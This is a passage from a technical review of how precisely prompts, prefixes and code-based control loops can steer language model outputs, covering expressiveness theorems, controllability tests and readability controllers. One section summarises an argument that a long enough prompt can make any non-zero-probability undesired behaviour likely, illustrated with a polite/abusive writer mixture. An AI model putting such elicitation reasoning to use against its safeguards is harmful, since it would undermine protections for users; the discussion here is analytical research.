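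*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves the equivalence for models in which each token can draw only on earlier ones. In these models, the vectors at the prompt positions depend only on the prompt, so one can compute them in advance and insert them as a prefix. The rest of the model runs as before, as long as the position numbering stays consistent.

The limit follows from the way attention weights add up to one. Suppose a token gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 to two words in the imposed text. If a prefix takes half of the total weight, the words are left with 0.3 and 0.2, and the ratio is still three to two. For a prefix consisting of one vector s that takes a share a of the weight,

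new output = a × W_v s + (1 − a) × old output.

Only the share a can vary with the imposed text, because the direction W_v s is fixed. Longer prefixes allow more directions, but in the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined, the weights on the prefix positions hardly changed from one input to another, so the direction hardly changed either.

In a small experiment, Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer to sort lists of digits in ascending order, then tried to make it sort them in descending order. Fine-tuning all the parameters worked. With prefix-tuning, the model still gave most weight to the smallest digits, and one of its answers began 0, 0, 0, 1, 3. They conclude that prompts can bring out or combine skills learned in training but may be unable to teach tasks that need new attention patterns.

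The proof holds exactly only for a layer whose input the prefix does not change, such as the first. After that layer, the prefix has altered the vectors of the imposed tokens, so the attention weights between them can change too. The claim about whole models is therefore weaker, and the published wording reflects this. One version of the abstract of *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* calls the methods "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning, while the April 2024 version calls them "potentially less expressive".

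*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes how much this limit matters. In its experiments, prefixes changed attention patterns considerably, and more so as they grew longer, yet still performed badly. It attributes the poor performance to each prefix vector having to both attract attention weight and push the output in a useful direction. The changes it measured are compatible with the limit if they include weight that moved from the imposed text to the prefix, which the formula above allows.

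*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves a related impossibility result for transformers with one layer. It gives a dataset of two examples for which no soft prompt makes such a model produce both correct outputs. The examples share a token, and the outputs at that token are too closely linked for a prompt to set them independently. Deployed models have many layers, so the proof does not directly apply to them.

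### Transformers that can run any program

A transformer with suitable weights can be far more controllable than these limits suggest. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) constructs one fixed transformer that can compute any function a computer program can, given the right prompt. Each function has its own prompt, which works for inputs of any length.

In Qiu and colleagues' construction, the prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes of zeros and ones. The machine's instructions are to move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on whether the current digit is 0 or 1, and halt. The prompt lists the instructions in order, and the transformer carries them out one at a time, writing each step as intermediate text. A fixed decoding rule extracts the answer at the end. If an ordinary computation takes t steps, the transformer needs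 at most on the order of t log t steps.

The proof shows that the prompt exists, and anyone who has a program for the function can easily find the prompt by translating the program. But Qiu and colleagues chose the model's weights by hand, and they assumed exact arithmetic and unlimited intermediate text. They also used hardmax attention, which puts all the attention on the highest-scoring token or splits it equally between ties. Deployed models learn their weights from data and have limited precision and room for text. The result therefore shows that control by prompt can be very general in principle, but not that any existing chatbot can be controlled this way.

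Petrov and colleagues built similar examples for soft prompts. In one of their transformers, a single virtual token can determine the response to every possible one-token message. With a vocabulary of three tokens, there are 3³ = 27 ways to assign a response to each message. A real token can select at most three of these assignments, while a virtual token can select any of the 27 because its numbers encode the desired response to each message.

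A trained model makes some use of this extra capacity. Petrov and colleagues varied one virtual token in LLaMA-7B and found 46,812 different ten-token outputs without searching exhaustively. That is more than they got from all the real tokens, but a tiny fraction of all possible ten-token texts.

### Very short and very long prompts

Yu and colleagues prove theorems about length that apply to transformers in general, but only when the difference in length between prompt and answer is extreme. They show that when an answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt hardly changes the answer's average log-probability per token. The prompt's share of the attention falls as text accumulates, so its influence is greatest at the start of the answer.

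Short prompts can still have a large effect on long outputs, because the theorem only compares the probability of one fixed answer with and without the prompt. In actual use, a request such as "Answer in French" changes the first few words, which then become part of the input. The model would probably continue in French even if someone removed the request at that point. Given those first words, the later tokens therefore have similar probabilities with and without the prompt, although the model would have written the whole answer in another language if the request had never been there.

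A prompt can also be too long. When it is long enough compared with the query and the answer, the model gives almost the same response to any two queries that have the same length and end in the same token. Yu and colleagues call this the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon". If ten such queries all need different answers, the average loss (the negative log-probability of the correct answer) cannot fall much below ln 10, or about 2.3. This corresponds to a typical probability of one in ten for the correct answer, no better than guessing which query the user asked.

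Yu and colleagues advise keeping the prompt's length in proportion to the answer's. They prove that this avoids both problems for certain transformers and tasks. The theorems guarantee that the problems begin at some threshold but don't give its value, and it could lie far beyond the lengths people use with deployed models. The paper's experiments are small demonstrations and do not settle where it lies.

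Yu and colleagues also prove that for some sets of queries, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers with prompts of manageable length. This seems to contradict the result of Qiu and colleagues, but Yu and colleagues reply that the earlier proof concerns a specially constructed transformer. The important difference is probably the attention rule. Hardmax can give all the weight to one token however long the prompt is, but softmax, which ordinary transformers use, always leaves some weight on every token, so a long prompt can reduce the weight on the rest of the input.

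### Reaching a meaning or a kind of behaviour

Someone steering a model often cares more about what a text means than about its exact words. Soatto and colleagues define a meaning as a set of sentences that a classifier treats as equivalent, so "The meeting is off" and "They cancelled the meeting" could count as the same target. This makes control easier than in the counting argument, where only one exact text counts as a success.

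Soatto and colleagues' claim that well-trained chatbots are controllable applies to meanings in this sense. They also describe a weaker level of control, at which a model can reach any meaning but only with some small probability. Both results are about whether a suitable prompt exists, given enough time and memory, and do not include a practical way to find it. They intend the results to cover deployed chatbots, but the results do so only if those chatbots meet their definition of "well-trained". The analysis is restricted to meaningful sentences, so it does not cover the garbled prompts that gradient-based searches usually produce.

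Wolf and colleagues similarly argued in 2023 that if a model has any non-zero probability of behaving in an undesired way, a long enough prompt can make that behaviour likely. Training that lowers the probability without reducing it to zero would then only increase the length of prompt required.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a model's text resembles a mixture of two writers, one polite and one abusive, with odds of 10,000 to 1 in favour of the polite one. Each sentence in the prompt that the abusive writer is twice as likely to write doubles the odds of abuse. After 14 such sentences, the abusive writer is more likely. If further training raises the starting odds in favour of the polite writer to a million to one, 20 sentences are enough.

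This argument is about whether a suitable prompt exists and how long it must be. It could apply to deployed models if the mixture describes them reasonably well and each new sentence adds evidence. The required prompt may be longer than an operator allows. The argument also doesn't cover software outside the model, such as a filter that blocks certain outputs.

The same reasoning implies that a prompt can select among the patterns a model learned but cannot always create a new combination of them. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a test with models trained to predict flips of coins with any chance of heads from 0 to 1. The aim was to adapt such a model to only two types of coin, for instance ones that land heads 20% or 80% of the time.

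A prefix of coin flips is evidence about the coin's chance of heads. Many heads make a high value more plausible, but no series of flips can leave two separate values plausible while ruling out everything between them. Soft prompts improved the predictions but could not make them optimal. It is unclear how far this limit applies to large language models, because their training data already contains many complicated mixtures.

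### The difficulty of finding the prompt

Even when a suitable prompt exists, no efficient search is guaranteed to find it unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false. Yu and colleagues proved that, given a transformer, a set of queries with desired answers, and a limit on prompt length, deciding whether a good enough prompt exists is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to such a problem, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe there is none.

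The proof converts a standard type of logic puzzle into a transformer and a task, so that a working prompt exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for finding prompts would therefore solve these puzzles quickly. The result holds even for a single query and answer, and under both greedy decoding and sampling.

NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and the transformers that encode logic puzzles may have little in common with deployed models. Bhargava and colleagues' searches took minutes and usually succeeded when the target was a likely next token. Still, the proof means that a better algorithm cannot remove all doubt about failed searches. For some models and targets, being certain that no prompt works may require testing an impractical number of prompts.

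A prompt that works on the examples used in the search may also fail on new ones. Yu and colleagues bound this gap. Suppose N examples come at random from the same source as future queries. With probability at least 1 − δ, the success rate on those examples differs from the long-run rate by no more than

(√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(0.5 ln(1/δ))) / √N

for every prompt of up to L tokens from a vocabulary of T. For a ten-token prompt, 30,000 tokens and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 takes about 90,000 examples.

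The guarantee applies to any transformer, including deployed ones, but it is very loose because it must hold for every possible prompt at once. A developer can get a much tighter estimate by choosing the prompt first and then testing it on fresh examples. Yu and colleagues also prove that to rule out failures for every model and task, the number of examples must grow in proportion to prompt length. In the worst case they construct, a long prompt works on all the examples used to choose it but fails on almost all others.

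## Measuring how accurately ordinary instructions control text

Most people steer a language model with ordinary requests, such as "make this more formal" or "use about fifty words", and they want to know how close the result will come. They can't learn this from the theorems about reachability, because the prompt that works may be a garbled string that nobody would think to write. A developer has to measure how accurate ordinary requests are for a given model, property of the text and way of asking.

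How accurately ordinary instructions control text depends heavily on the kind of target. In *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026), asking for an answer in German scored 96.6% and asking for Spanish scored 99.1%, averaged over nine models, on a measure that combines success with the relevance of the answer. Language is a category, but formality and reading difficulty vary by degree. A model can fall short of the requested degree or go past it, so the measured accuracy is much lower.

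### Setting up a controllability test

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, describe a general test of this kind. The team, mostly from Apple, treats a conversation as a control process in which every user message is an input and every reply is a new state. The test needs no access to the model's weights. Whoever runs it first makes four choices:

1. **A readout.** For formality, the team used a separate neural network that scores a text from 0 (informal) to 1 (formal).
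2. **A tolerance, γ.** A value counts as reached if some output lands within γ of it. The team set γ to 0.1 for formality. Without a tolerance almost no exact value would ever count, because prompts made of discrete tokens can't produce every number on a continuous scale. Categories such as "even" and "odd" need no tolerance.
3. **A distribution of requests.** The program drew a number at random between 0 and 100 and asked for a story that was that percentage formal. If the reply missed, a second template told the model whether it had been too formal or too informal, and repeated both the requested score and the measured one. A conversation could last five turns.
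4. **A set of starting texts.** These are the imposed text. The team had another model, Mistral-7B, write conversation openings that had nothing to do with formality.

The program then takes one starting text, runs many conversations with randomly drawn requests, and records the readout after a fixed number of turns. Every value within γ of a recorded one belongs to the estimated reachable set for that starting text. The program repeats this for the other starting texts. The estimated controllable set contains only the values that appear in every estimated reachable set.

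Suppose the property is the length of a string, from 1 to 10 characters, and there are three starting texts. The program obtains lengths of 2, 3, 5 and 8 from the first text, 2, 3 and 5 from the second, and 3, 5 and 8 from the third. Only 3 and 5 are in all three sets, so the coverage, or share of the range that is controllable, is 0.2.

### How many conversations the test needs

Two formulas give the number of conversations. The first concerns a single starting text. Divide the range of the readout into N bins, which for formality with γ = 0.1 means ten. A bin matters only if at least a share p of the randomly drawn requests lead to it. One conversation misses such a bin with a probability of at most 1 − p, so m conversations all miss it with a probability of at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing at least one of the N bins is then at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. Keeping this below a chosen value δ_R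 requires

m ≥ ln(δ_R / N) / ln(1 − p),

and m must also be at least N.

The second formula gives the number of starting texts, k. A value counts as controllable if it is reachable from at least a share 1 − α of all possible starting texts. A value that falls below this standard survives k randomly chosen starting texts with a probability of at most (1 − α)ᵏ. Cheng and colleagues allow a small amount ε of wrongly included values and a probability δ_C of exceeding it. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity that cannot be negative can be far above its average, then gives

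k ≥ ln(ε δ_C) / ln(1 − α).

All k reachable sets have to be right as well, so the overall confidence is (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)ᵏ.

For the formality test, the team used α = 0.1, p = ε = 0.05 and an overall confidence of 95%. Their software searches for the split between δ_C and δ_R that needs the fewest conversations. Values of about 0.033 and 0.00029 reproduce the published numbers:

- k ≥ ln(0.05 × 0.033) / ln 0.9 = 60.8, so 61 starting texts
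- m ≥ ln(0.00029 / 10) / ln 0.95 = 203.7, so 204 request sequences for each
- overall confidence = 0.967 × 0.99971⁶¹ = 0.95

The whole test therefore takes 61 × 204 = 12,444 conversations per model and type of prompt. The first formula is somewhat conservative because it assumes nothing about how the model's outputs are distributed. When Cheng and colleagues checked it on a single starting text with Gemma3-4B, a small open model from Google, the formula gave 104 conversations, but about 40 were enough.

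Stricter standards require more samples. An operator who can't accept failure from one starting text in ten might choose α = 0.01, which raises k from 61 to 638 if δ_C stays the same. Adding bins also requires more samples, mainly because p has to fall as N rises. With a hundred equally likely bins, for example, each receives only 1% of the outputs, so a threshold of p = 0.05 would discard every bin. The direct effect of N is small, since it appears only inside a logarithm.

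In the paper's example of the first formula, a toxicity score with N = 8, p = 0.001 and δ = 0.05 requires 2,204 conversations, but the formula actually gives 5,073. The smaller number results if the logarithm in the numerator is to base 10 and the one in the denominator is to base e.

### What a pass or a fail means

The guarantee holds only for the chosen readout, requests and starting texts. A model that passes with conversation openings from Mistral-7B could fail when the starting text is a hostile email. With α = 0.1, a value can also count as controllable even if, for up to a tenth of the starting texts, no request in the test produces it.

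A fail is weaker evidence than a pass. The estimate avoids false negatives only for values that are reachable from every starting text, although Cheng and colleagues state that it has none. By their own definition, a value reachable from 95% of starting texts belongs in the set. But it must remain after all 61 intersections, and a single starting text from which it can't be reached is enough to remove it. The probability that it remains is 0.95⁶¹, or about 4%.

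Coverage also doesn't show whether the model did as it was asked. In the invented example below, a user asks each of three models for text with formality scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

| Model | Scores obtained, in order | Coverage (γ = 0.1) | Mean absolute error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Always 0.2 too formal | 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 |
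| Reversed | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −1 |

The reversed model has the same coverage as the exact one, because it still produces every score in the range for some request. Cheng and colleagues therefore report calibration separately. The mean absolute error is the average distance between the requested score and the result. The rank correlation shows whether higher requests produce higher scores, and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation shows whether the relation is close to a straight line. The second model in the table has a perfect rank correlation despite its error, and a user who knew the offset could correct for it by requesting a lower score.

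### Formality: examples, feedback and size

The team tested three instruction-tuned models with three or four billion parameters: SmolLM3-3B from Hugging Face, Qwen3-4B from Alibaba and Gemma3-4B. When the request contained no examples, none of them was fully controllable within five turns, and all three tended to produce formal text. The team then added five sample sentences labelled 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% formal. With these, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B reached a coverage of 1.00 by the fifth turn, and SmolLM3-3B reached 0.57.

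Qwen3-4B was also the best calibrated of the three models when given examples, with a median error of 0.09. Part of its success came from imitating those examples. In the conversations the team read, it picked the example closest to the requested score and changed a few words. When asked for a score of 25.65%, it turned the 25% example, "Wow I'm so tired", into a complaint about being tired of the weather.

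This makes sense, because "25.65% formal" has meaning only on the scoring network's scale. A human writer couldn't meet that target either without seeing how the network scores some sentences. The errors without examples therefore reflect both the model's inability to adjust its style finely and its lack of information about the scale. The test doesn't separate these causes, but the large effect of five example sentences suggests that the missing information accounts for a good part of the errors.

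Feedback did not always work better than examples. For Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, five examples and a single turn gave wider coverage than five turns of feedback without examples. For SmolLM3-3B, the feedback gave wider coverage. It included the requested score, the measured score and the direction of the error, which would be enough information for a simple device like a thermostat to settle on its target. The models often overshot, and this was more visible for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B when they also had examples.

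Three published conversations with Qwen3-4B show how uneven this was:

| Requested score | Scores after successive turns |
|---|---|
| 25.65% | 12.27%, then 25.24% |
| 76.19% | 64.04%, then 76.31% |
| 96.31% | 99.72%, 99.64%, 99.62%, 99.64%, then a repeat of an earlier sentence |

In the first two conversations, one correction brought the score to within half a percentage point of the target. In the third, the program told the model four times that its text was too formal. The model kept changing the end of one sentence about proceeding to a designated location, and finally returned to a version it had already tried. This conversation still ended within the tolerance of 0.1, so a coverage test would count it as a hit.

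The team also compared Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, without examples. Coverage kept rising up to the largest model, but calibration improved mainly among the smaller ones and then levelled off. The 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested formality score by about 0.25 on average, only modestly better than the 0.33 expected from random guessing. Giving the four-billion-parameter model five examples evidently helped more than increasing its size to 14 billion parameters without examples.

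### Counting letters and choosing even numbers

Tasks whose outputs can be measured exactly avoid the problem of an unknown scale. Cheng and colleagues asked for an even or odd integer, a string of 1 to 10 characters, and a sentence with a given average word length between 2 and 10 letters. The table shows coverage after five turns, with five examples and greedy decoding.

| Property | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
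|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| String length | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Average word length | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| Even or odd integer | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Calibration was good on the two simplest tasks. Qwen3-4B gave a number of the right kind every time, and the string lengths from Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B mostly matched the requests. Even SmolLM3-3B was usually right about even and odd, but its coverage was zero because coverage is a strict intersection across starting texts. If the model fails to produce an even number from one starting text and an odd number from another, both categories are excluded, however well it does from the other 59.

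When the models sampled their outputs, all three had a coverage of 1.00 for even and odd numbers, but their accuracy got worse. Random variation probably made each kind of number more likely to appear at least once, including when the request was for the other kind. An operator who looked only at coverage would wrongly conclude that sampling had improved control.

Average word length was the hardest task, and the models did worst when asked for long words. Qwen3-4B often produced stock sentences such as "A cat sat on a mat". The prompt may be part of the cause, because four of its five examples average four letters or less per word. The fifth, "Stop redistribution!", is labeled as averaging 10 letters, but its words have 4 and 14 letters, so the average is 9. Different examples might have changed the ranking of the models, as in any test that uses a single template.

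For longer texts, the wording of the constraint also matters. *Length Value Model* (2026) describes LIFEBench, a benchmark of 10,800 requests that combines 360 tasks with ten target lengths and three kinds of constraint (equal to, at most and at least). A single sentence satisfies "at most 500 words", so results for the three kinds need to be reported separately. Models also have a maximum output length that no prompt can extend, and for this reason *LARFT* (2026) leaves targets of 4,000 words or more out of its evaluation.

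### Miscalibration and side effects

Each test so far measured only one property. A person who asks for a harder text usually wants its other properties to stay the same, and measuring difficulty alone can't show whether they did. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) represents each text as a point in a space with one dimension per property. The original text is z₀, the requested result is z\*, and the model's output is ẑ. The steering error is the distance between z\* and ẑ.

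They then split the error in two. One part lies along the line from z₀ to z\*, and the other is at right angles to it:

miscalibration = length of the part along the line / distance from z₀ to z\*

side effects = length of the part at right angles / distance from z₀ to ẑ

Miscalibration means that the model made the requested change too large or too small. Side effects, which Chang and colleagues call orthogonality, are changes that nobody asked for. Suppose a text has a reading difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.4, and the user wants a difficulty of 0.7 and the same formality. The request is then a move of 0.4 along the difficulty axis alone.

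| Output (difficulty, formality) | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.4) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
| (0.6, 0.7) | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| (0.3, 0.4), text unchanged | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0 |

In the second row, the text has exactly the requested difficulty, so it would get full marks on a test of difficulty alone, but it has also become much more formal. The last row shows why measuring side effects alone isn't enough either, since a model can avoid them by returning the text unchanged.

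Chang and colleagues measured four properties with fixed formulas: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and number of words. Their formality measure counts parts of speech, unlike the neural network that Cheng and colleagues used. Chang's team took 64 texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and summaries of television episodes, and gave each one 32 goals, for a total of 2,048 requests. Each goal changed three of the four properties. Instead of numbers, the requests used "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones. To avoid penalising a model for the vagueness of these words, the researchers grouped targets and outputs into the same coarse steps before comparing them.

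Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, had a median steering error of 0.452, and GPT-4.1 had 0.429. Choosing levels at random gave 0.770. Larger models were better calibrated, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.455 for the 70-billion-parameter version. Side effects hardly improved, and the lowest median was 0.718, for Llama-3.3-70B. The side-effect measure is the sine of the angle between the requested change and the actual one, so the typical rewrite was at least 46 degrees away from the requested direction.

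When asked to make a text harder to read, with no mention of formality, Llama-3.3-70B tended to make it more formal as a side effect. Difficulty and formality often go together in ordinary writing, although the formulas allow a text to have one without the other. The median error was 0.404 when a request matched this association, for example by asking for a harder and more formal text, and 0.535 when a request went against it.

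### Better wording and repeated attempts

Some prompt wordings reduced side effects a little, but none came close to removing them. The default prompt already warned the model to leave everything else alone. Chang and colleagues tried versions with and without this warning, some with specific advice on how to change each property and some that asked the model to explain its edits before making them. With Llama-3.1-8B, removing the warning and adding the advice reduced miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, perhaps because the warning had made the model too cautious about changing anything.

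The researchers got better results when they sampled several rewrites for each request and kept the one with the smallest measured error. With four attempts, Llama-3.1-8B reached a median error of 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's with a single attempt. Beyond that, each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031. The model could therefore produce suitable rewrites, but the request did not make them likely enough for a single attempt to find one reliably.

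Changing a model's weights can make accurate rewrites more common. In a simpler test with only difficulty and formality, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with rewards for low steering error. Its mean error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, compared with 0.210 for the best of 128 attempts by the untrained model. Mean side effects rose from 0.147 to 0.160, but this comparison favors the untrained model, which returned 13% of the texts unchanged. Unchanged texts count as free of side effects, and the model no longer returned any after training.

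### From a general aim to a single word

A request can also be more or less specific. Someone who wants enthusiasm can ask for enthusiasm, for a celebratory tone, or for the word "hooray". In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built the SteerEval benchmark around these three levels: what to express, how to express it, and which exact words to use. The benchmark covers language features, personality and sentiment, with eight targets at each level in each of these areas, or 72 in all. Each target has 30 test questions.

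The tests used three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. GPT-4.1-mini rated each answer from 0 to 4 for how well it showed the target, how well it followed the original instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low. The table shows this score averaged over the three subject areas.

| Model and prompt | What to express | How to express it | Exact words |
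|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction only | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B, with three examples | 3.02 | 3.22 | 3.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, instruction only | 2.75 | 2.84 | 3.11 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, with three examples | 3.08 | 3.36 | 3.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction only | 2.85 | 3.12 | 2.72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with three examples | 3.33 | 3.50 | 3.21 |

Xu and colleagues report that control often degrades at finer levels, but the table shows the steep drop in activation steering and no consistent decline for prompting. On Gemma-2-9B, the best steering method fell from about 3.0 at the first level to 1.9 at the third, and the two others fell almost to zero. A prompt can easily name a word such as "hooray", which is apparently hard to encode in a steering vector.

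Average scores near 3 out of 4 still leave many failures. At the level of exact words, models given no examples averaged between 2.36 and 2.57 on the sentiment targets. If the judge had given only zeros and fours, the required word would be missing from more than a third of the answers. A program that searched for the word would have shown how often it was missing, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model judge may score too high or too low at this level.

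These ratings also can't be compared with the formality errors above. A score of 3 means a judge found the target reasonably well expressed. SteerEval doesn't specify a particular amount of enthusiasm, so it can't be used to detect the miscalibration that Cheng and Chang and their colleagues measured.

### Evidence on frontier models

None of these graded tests included a frontier model released in 2026, so their error figures should not be carried over to today's systems. The models in GenCtrl and SteerEval have at most 14 billion parameters, and the strongest commercial model in the main results of Chang and colleagues was GPT-4.1. Calibration improved with model size, which gives some reason to expect smaller errors along the requested direction, but the tests gave no similar reason to expect smaller side effects.

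Some evidence from more recent models concerns whether they comply at all. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, gave six frontier models from different companies 300 pairs of prompts, each with a plain version and a version written to steer the model's behaviour. The models also judged each other's answers, with the source of each answer hidden. On 99 of 100 steered items of one type, GPT-5 gave the answer without showing its reasoning, while the other five models never did so in 500 responses. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also resisted some explicit instructions to suppress something, and the other four models never did.

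A more capable model does not necessarily follow prompts more often. Jalal-Kamali suggests no single ranking of the models by steerability, because they differed both in how much the prompts changed their output and in what they did when they didn't follow the prompt. A company that replaces one frontier model with another would need to repeat its tests, even if the new model is better at everything else.

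### Why a reachable target can still be missed

It may seem odd that a model can't write a sentence of medium formality on request when the search experiments of 2023 found a short prompt for most of the likely next tokens.

The searches could use any short string of tokens, while Cheng and colleagues allowed only one template with a number in it, followed by fixed feedback messages. When they report that a model is not controllable, the result applies only to those requests, and other prompts may well succeed. They acknowledge this in a footnote, which says that before running the formality test they checked by hand that some input could produce scores near both 0 and 1.

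Obedience is a stricter standard again. Let u_y be the plain request for the value y. For a starting text x₀ and a readout h, the two conditions are

reachable: h(output for u and x₀) = y for **some** allowed prompt u

obedient: h(output for u_y and x₀) = y for **the** request u_y

The model in the earlier table that is always 0.2 too formal can reach a score of 0.6 when asked for 0.4, but it fails when asked for 0.6. A search can try many prompts and keep whichever works, even one that appears to ask for something else, whereas a user makes one request and gets one answer.

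The searches also targeted a single token, while formality and reading difficulty depend on every word in a passage. The 2023 experiments used base models, which a plain request would have steered poorly. None of these studies ran both tests on the same model and target, and it remains unknown how accurately an optimised string could control the formality of a whole paragraph.

The gap between the two standards is useful in practice when a model's errors are regular. If requests for 0.4 produce 0.6, a developer who wants 0.6 can request 0.4. This works only to the extent that the error stays the same across starting texts. In the word-length test, all three models' calibration varied widely between starting texts, so a correction learned from one conversation could make the next one less accurate.

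## Building a controller in code that measures and corrects

Adjusting the request once can correct a constant error, but when the error varies from text to text, a controller has to measure each draft and respond to it. Ordinary code can do this when the requirement is computable, such as a word count, a reading grade or the presence of a required name.

A loop of this kind has seven steps:

1. Write the acceptance test as a function that returns true or false. "About 300 words" might become "between 270 and 360 words".
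2. Ask the model for a draft.
3. Measure the draft with the readout.
4. If the draft fails, choose a correction that suits the error and ask the model to make it.
5. Check that the edited text still contains whatever the edit was not supposed to change.
6. Keep or discard the edit, and repeat until a text passes or the program reaches its limit on attempts.
7. Store every draft with its measurements and the decision, so that someone can later find out why the program accepted a text.

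### A loop for reading difficulty

*A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (Zhou, Siddeeq and colleagues, 2026) describes a control loop built at Tampere University in Finland to produce English reading passages of a chosen length and difficulty. The model writes the first draft and edits it, while code takes every measurement and makes every decision.

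A user picks one of five difficulty levels, and each level is a band of US school grades. Levels 1 to 4 cover grades 6–8, 8–10, 10–12 and 12–14, and Level 5 covers 14–20. The readout g is the average of four established readability formulas, which all rely on surface features of the text. One of them, the Flesch-Kincaid grade, is

grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59.

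A passage with 25 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word has a grade of 14.2. Splitting its sentences until they average 15 words lowers the grade to 10.3 without changing the vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues average the four formulas because their scores rarely all fall inside one narrow band.

The program corrects length first. In pilot runs the drafts were too short, especially at the easier levels, so the program multiplies the target length by a factor that falls from 1.40 at Level 1 to 1.00 at Levels 4 and 5. For a 300-word passage at Level 1, it requests 420 words and accepts 270 to 360.

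It then measures how far the grade is from the centre c of the band, in units of half the band's width h:

D = |g − c| / h.

A text is inside the band when D is at most 1. If it is outside, the program prompts the model to replace words, restructure sentences or do both, depending on where the mismatch is. The model makes local replacements because rewriting the whole passage would undo the progress so far.

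Simplifying a text can remove facts, since deleting a long name or an awkward figure is an easy way to lower a readability score. The program therefore lists the names, numbers and main keywords in the source and computes the share of each that survives the edit:

fidelity = 0.45 × (share of names) + 0.35 × (share of numbers) + 0.20 × (share of keywords).

An edit must score at least 0.72, or 0.85 for some small edits. It must also bring the text into the band or reduce D. The program discards any edit that fails either test and tries another type of edit. It stops when a text reaches the band or after five rounds.

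### One passage through the loop

Suppose a user wants a Level 3 passage and the first draft has a grade of 16.5. The band runs from 10 to 12, so its centre is 11 and its half-width is 1, which gives D = 5.5. The words and the sentences are too difficult, so the program asks the model to change both.

Suppose the source contains four names, five numbers and ten keywords. The edited text keeps all the names, four of the numbers and seven of the keywords, so its fidelity is 0.45 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.20 × 0.7 = 0.87. Its grade is now 12.6, which is still too high, but the program keeps the edit because D has fallen to 1.6. The table shows the results for this invented passage through the end of the run.

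| Text | Grade | D | Fidelity | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 16.5 | 5.5 | – | Edit words and sentences |
| Words and sentences edited | 12.6 | 1.6 | 0.87 | Keep, and edit again |
| Words edited further | 11.3 | 0.3 | 0.60 | Discard |
| Sentences edited instead | 11.7 | 0.7 | 0.87 | Accept |

The third text is closest to the centre of the band, but it has lost two of the four names and two of the five numbers. The program goes back to the second text and tries a different edit. It never continues from a text that is further from the target, so a model that overshoots badly wastes one attempt but doesn't undo earlier progress.

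### What the loop achieved

Zhou and colleagues first tested how often a single prompt produced a passage in the right band. They planned 40 jobs for each of three commercial models, one for each combination of four topics, five levels and two lengths. For each model, 38 of the 40 jobs returned a text. To test the loop, they had it adapt existing passages to a target level, 80 times for each of three models. Two of the models were used in both tests.

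| Model | In band after one prompt | In band after the loop | Average edit rounds | Tokens per accepted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 31.6% | 92.5% | 1.78 | 19,605 |
| grok-4.1-fast | 21.1% | 98.8% | 1.74 | 15,949 |
| gemini-3-flash | 31.6% | not tested | – | – |
| deepseek-v3.2 | not tested | 95.0% | 1.68 | 8,754 |

In total, 32 of the 114 single prompts succeeded, compared with 229 of the 240 loop runs. Average fidelity was 0.92 to 0.93, well above the threshold. The token counts are high for passages of a few hundred words, partly because they include every call the loop made.

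The success rates show that the loop can move a number into a chosen interval. They are little evidence that people find the texts easier, because the loop edits each text until it passes the same test that defines success. Zhou and colleagues call the figures "close to tautological" as statements about difficulty. This objection matters less when the number is itself the requirement, for example when a label has to fit into 40 characters on a screen.

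The two tests are also not closely comparable, because one starts from a topic and the other from a finished passage. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many of those passages were already in the target band. The baseline also averaged about two calls per job rather than one, because the program regenerated drafts of the wrong length, though it chose between drafts by length and not by difficulty. These differences probably don't account for a gap of more than 60 percentage points, but we can't tell from the study how much of the gap comes from the feedback.

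The content check can miss serious errors because it only looks for missing names and numbers. An edit that changes "increased by 20 percent" to "decreased by 20 percent" gets a full score. An edited text with a fidelity of 0.92 still mentions most of the same names and numbers, but it may make different claims about them. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding a check for factual consistency, which would probably require another language model.

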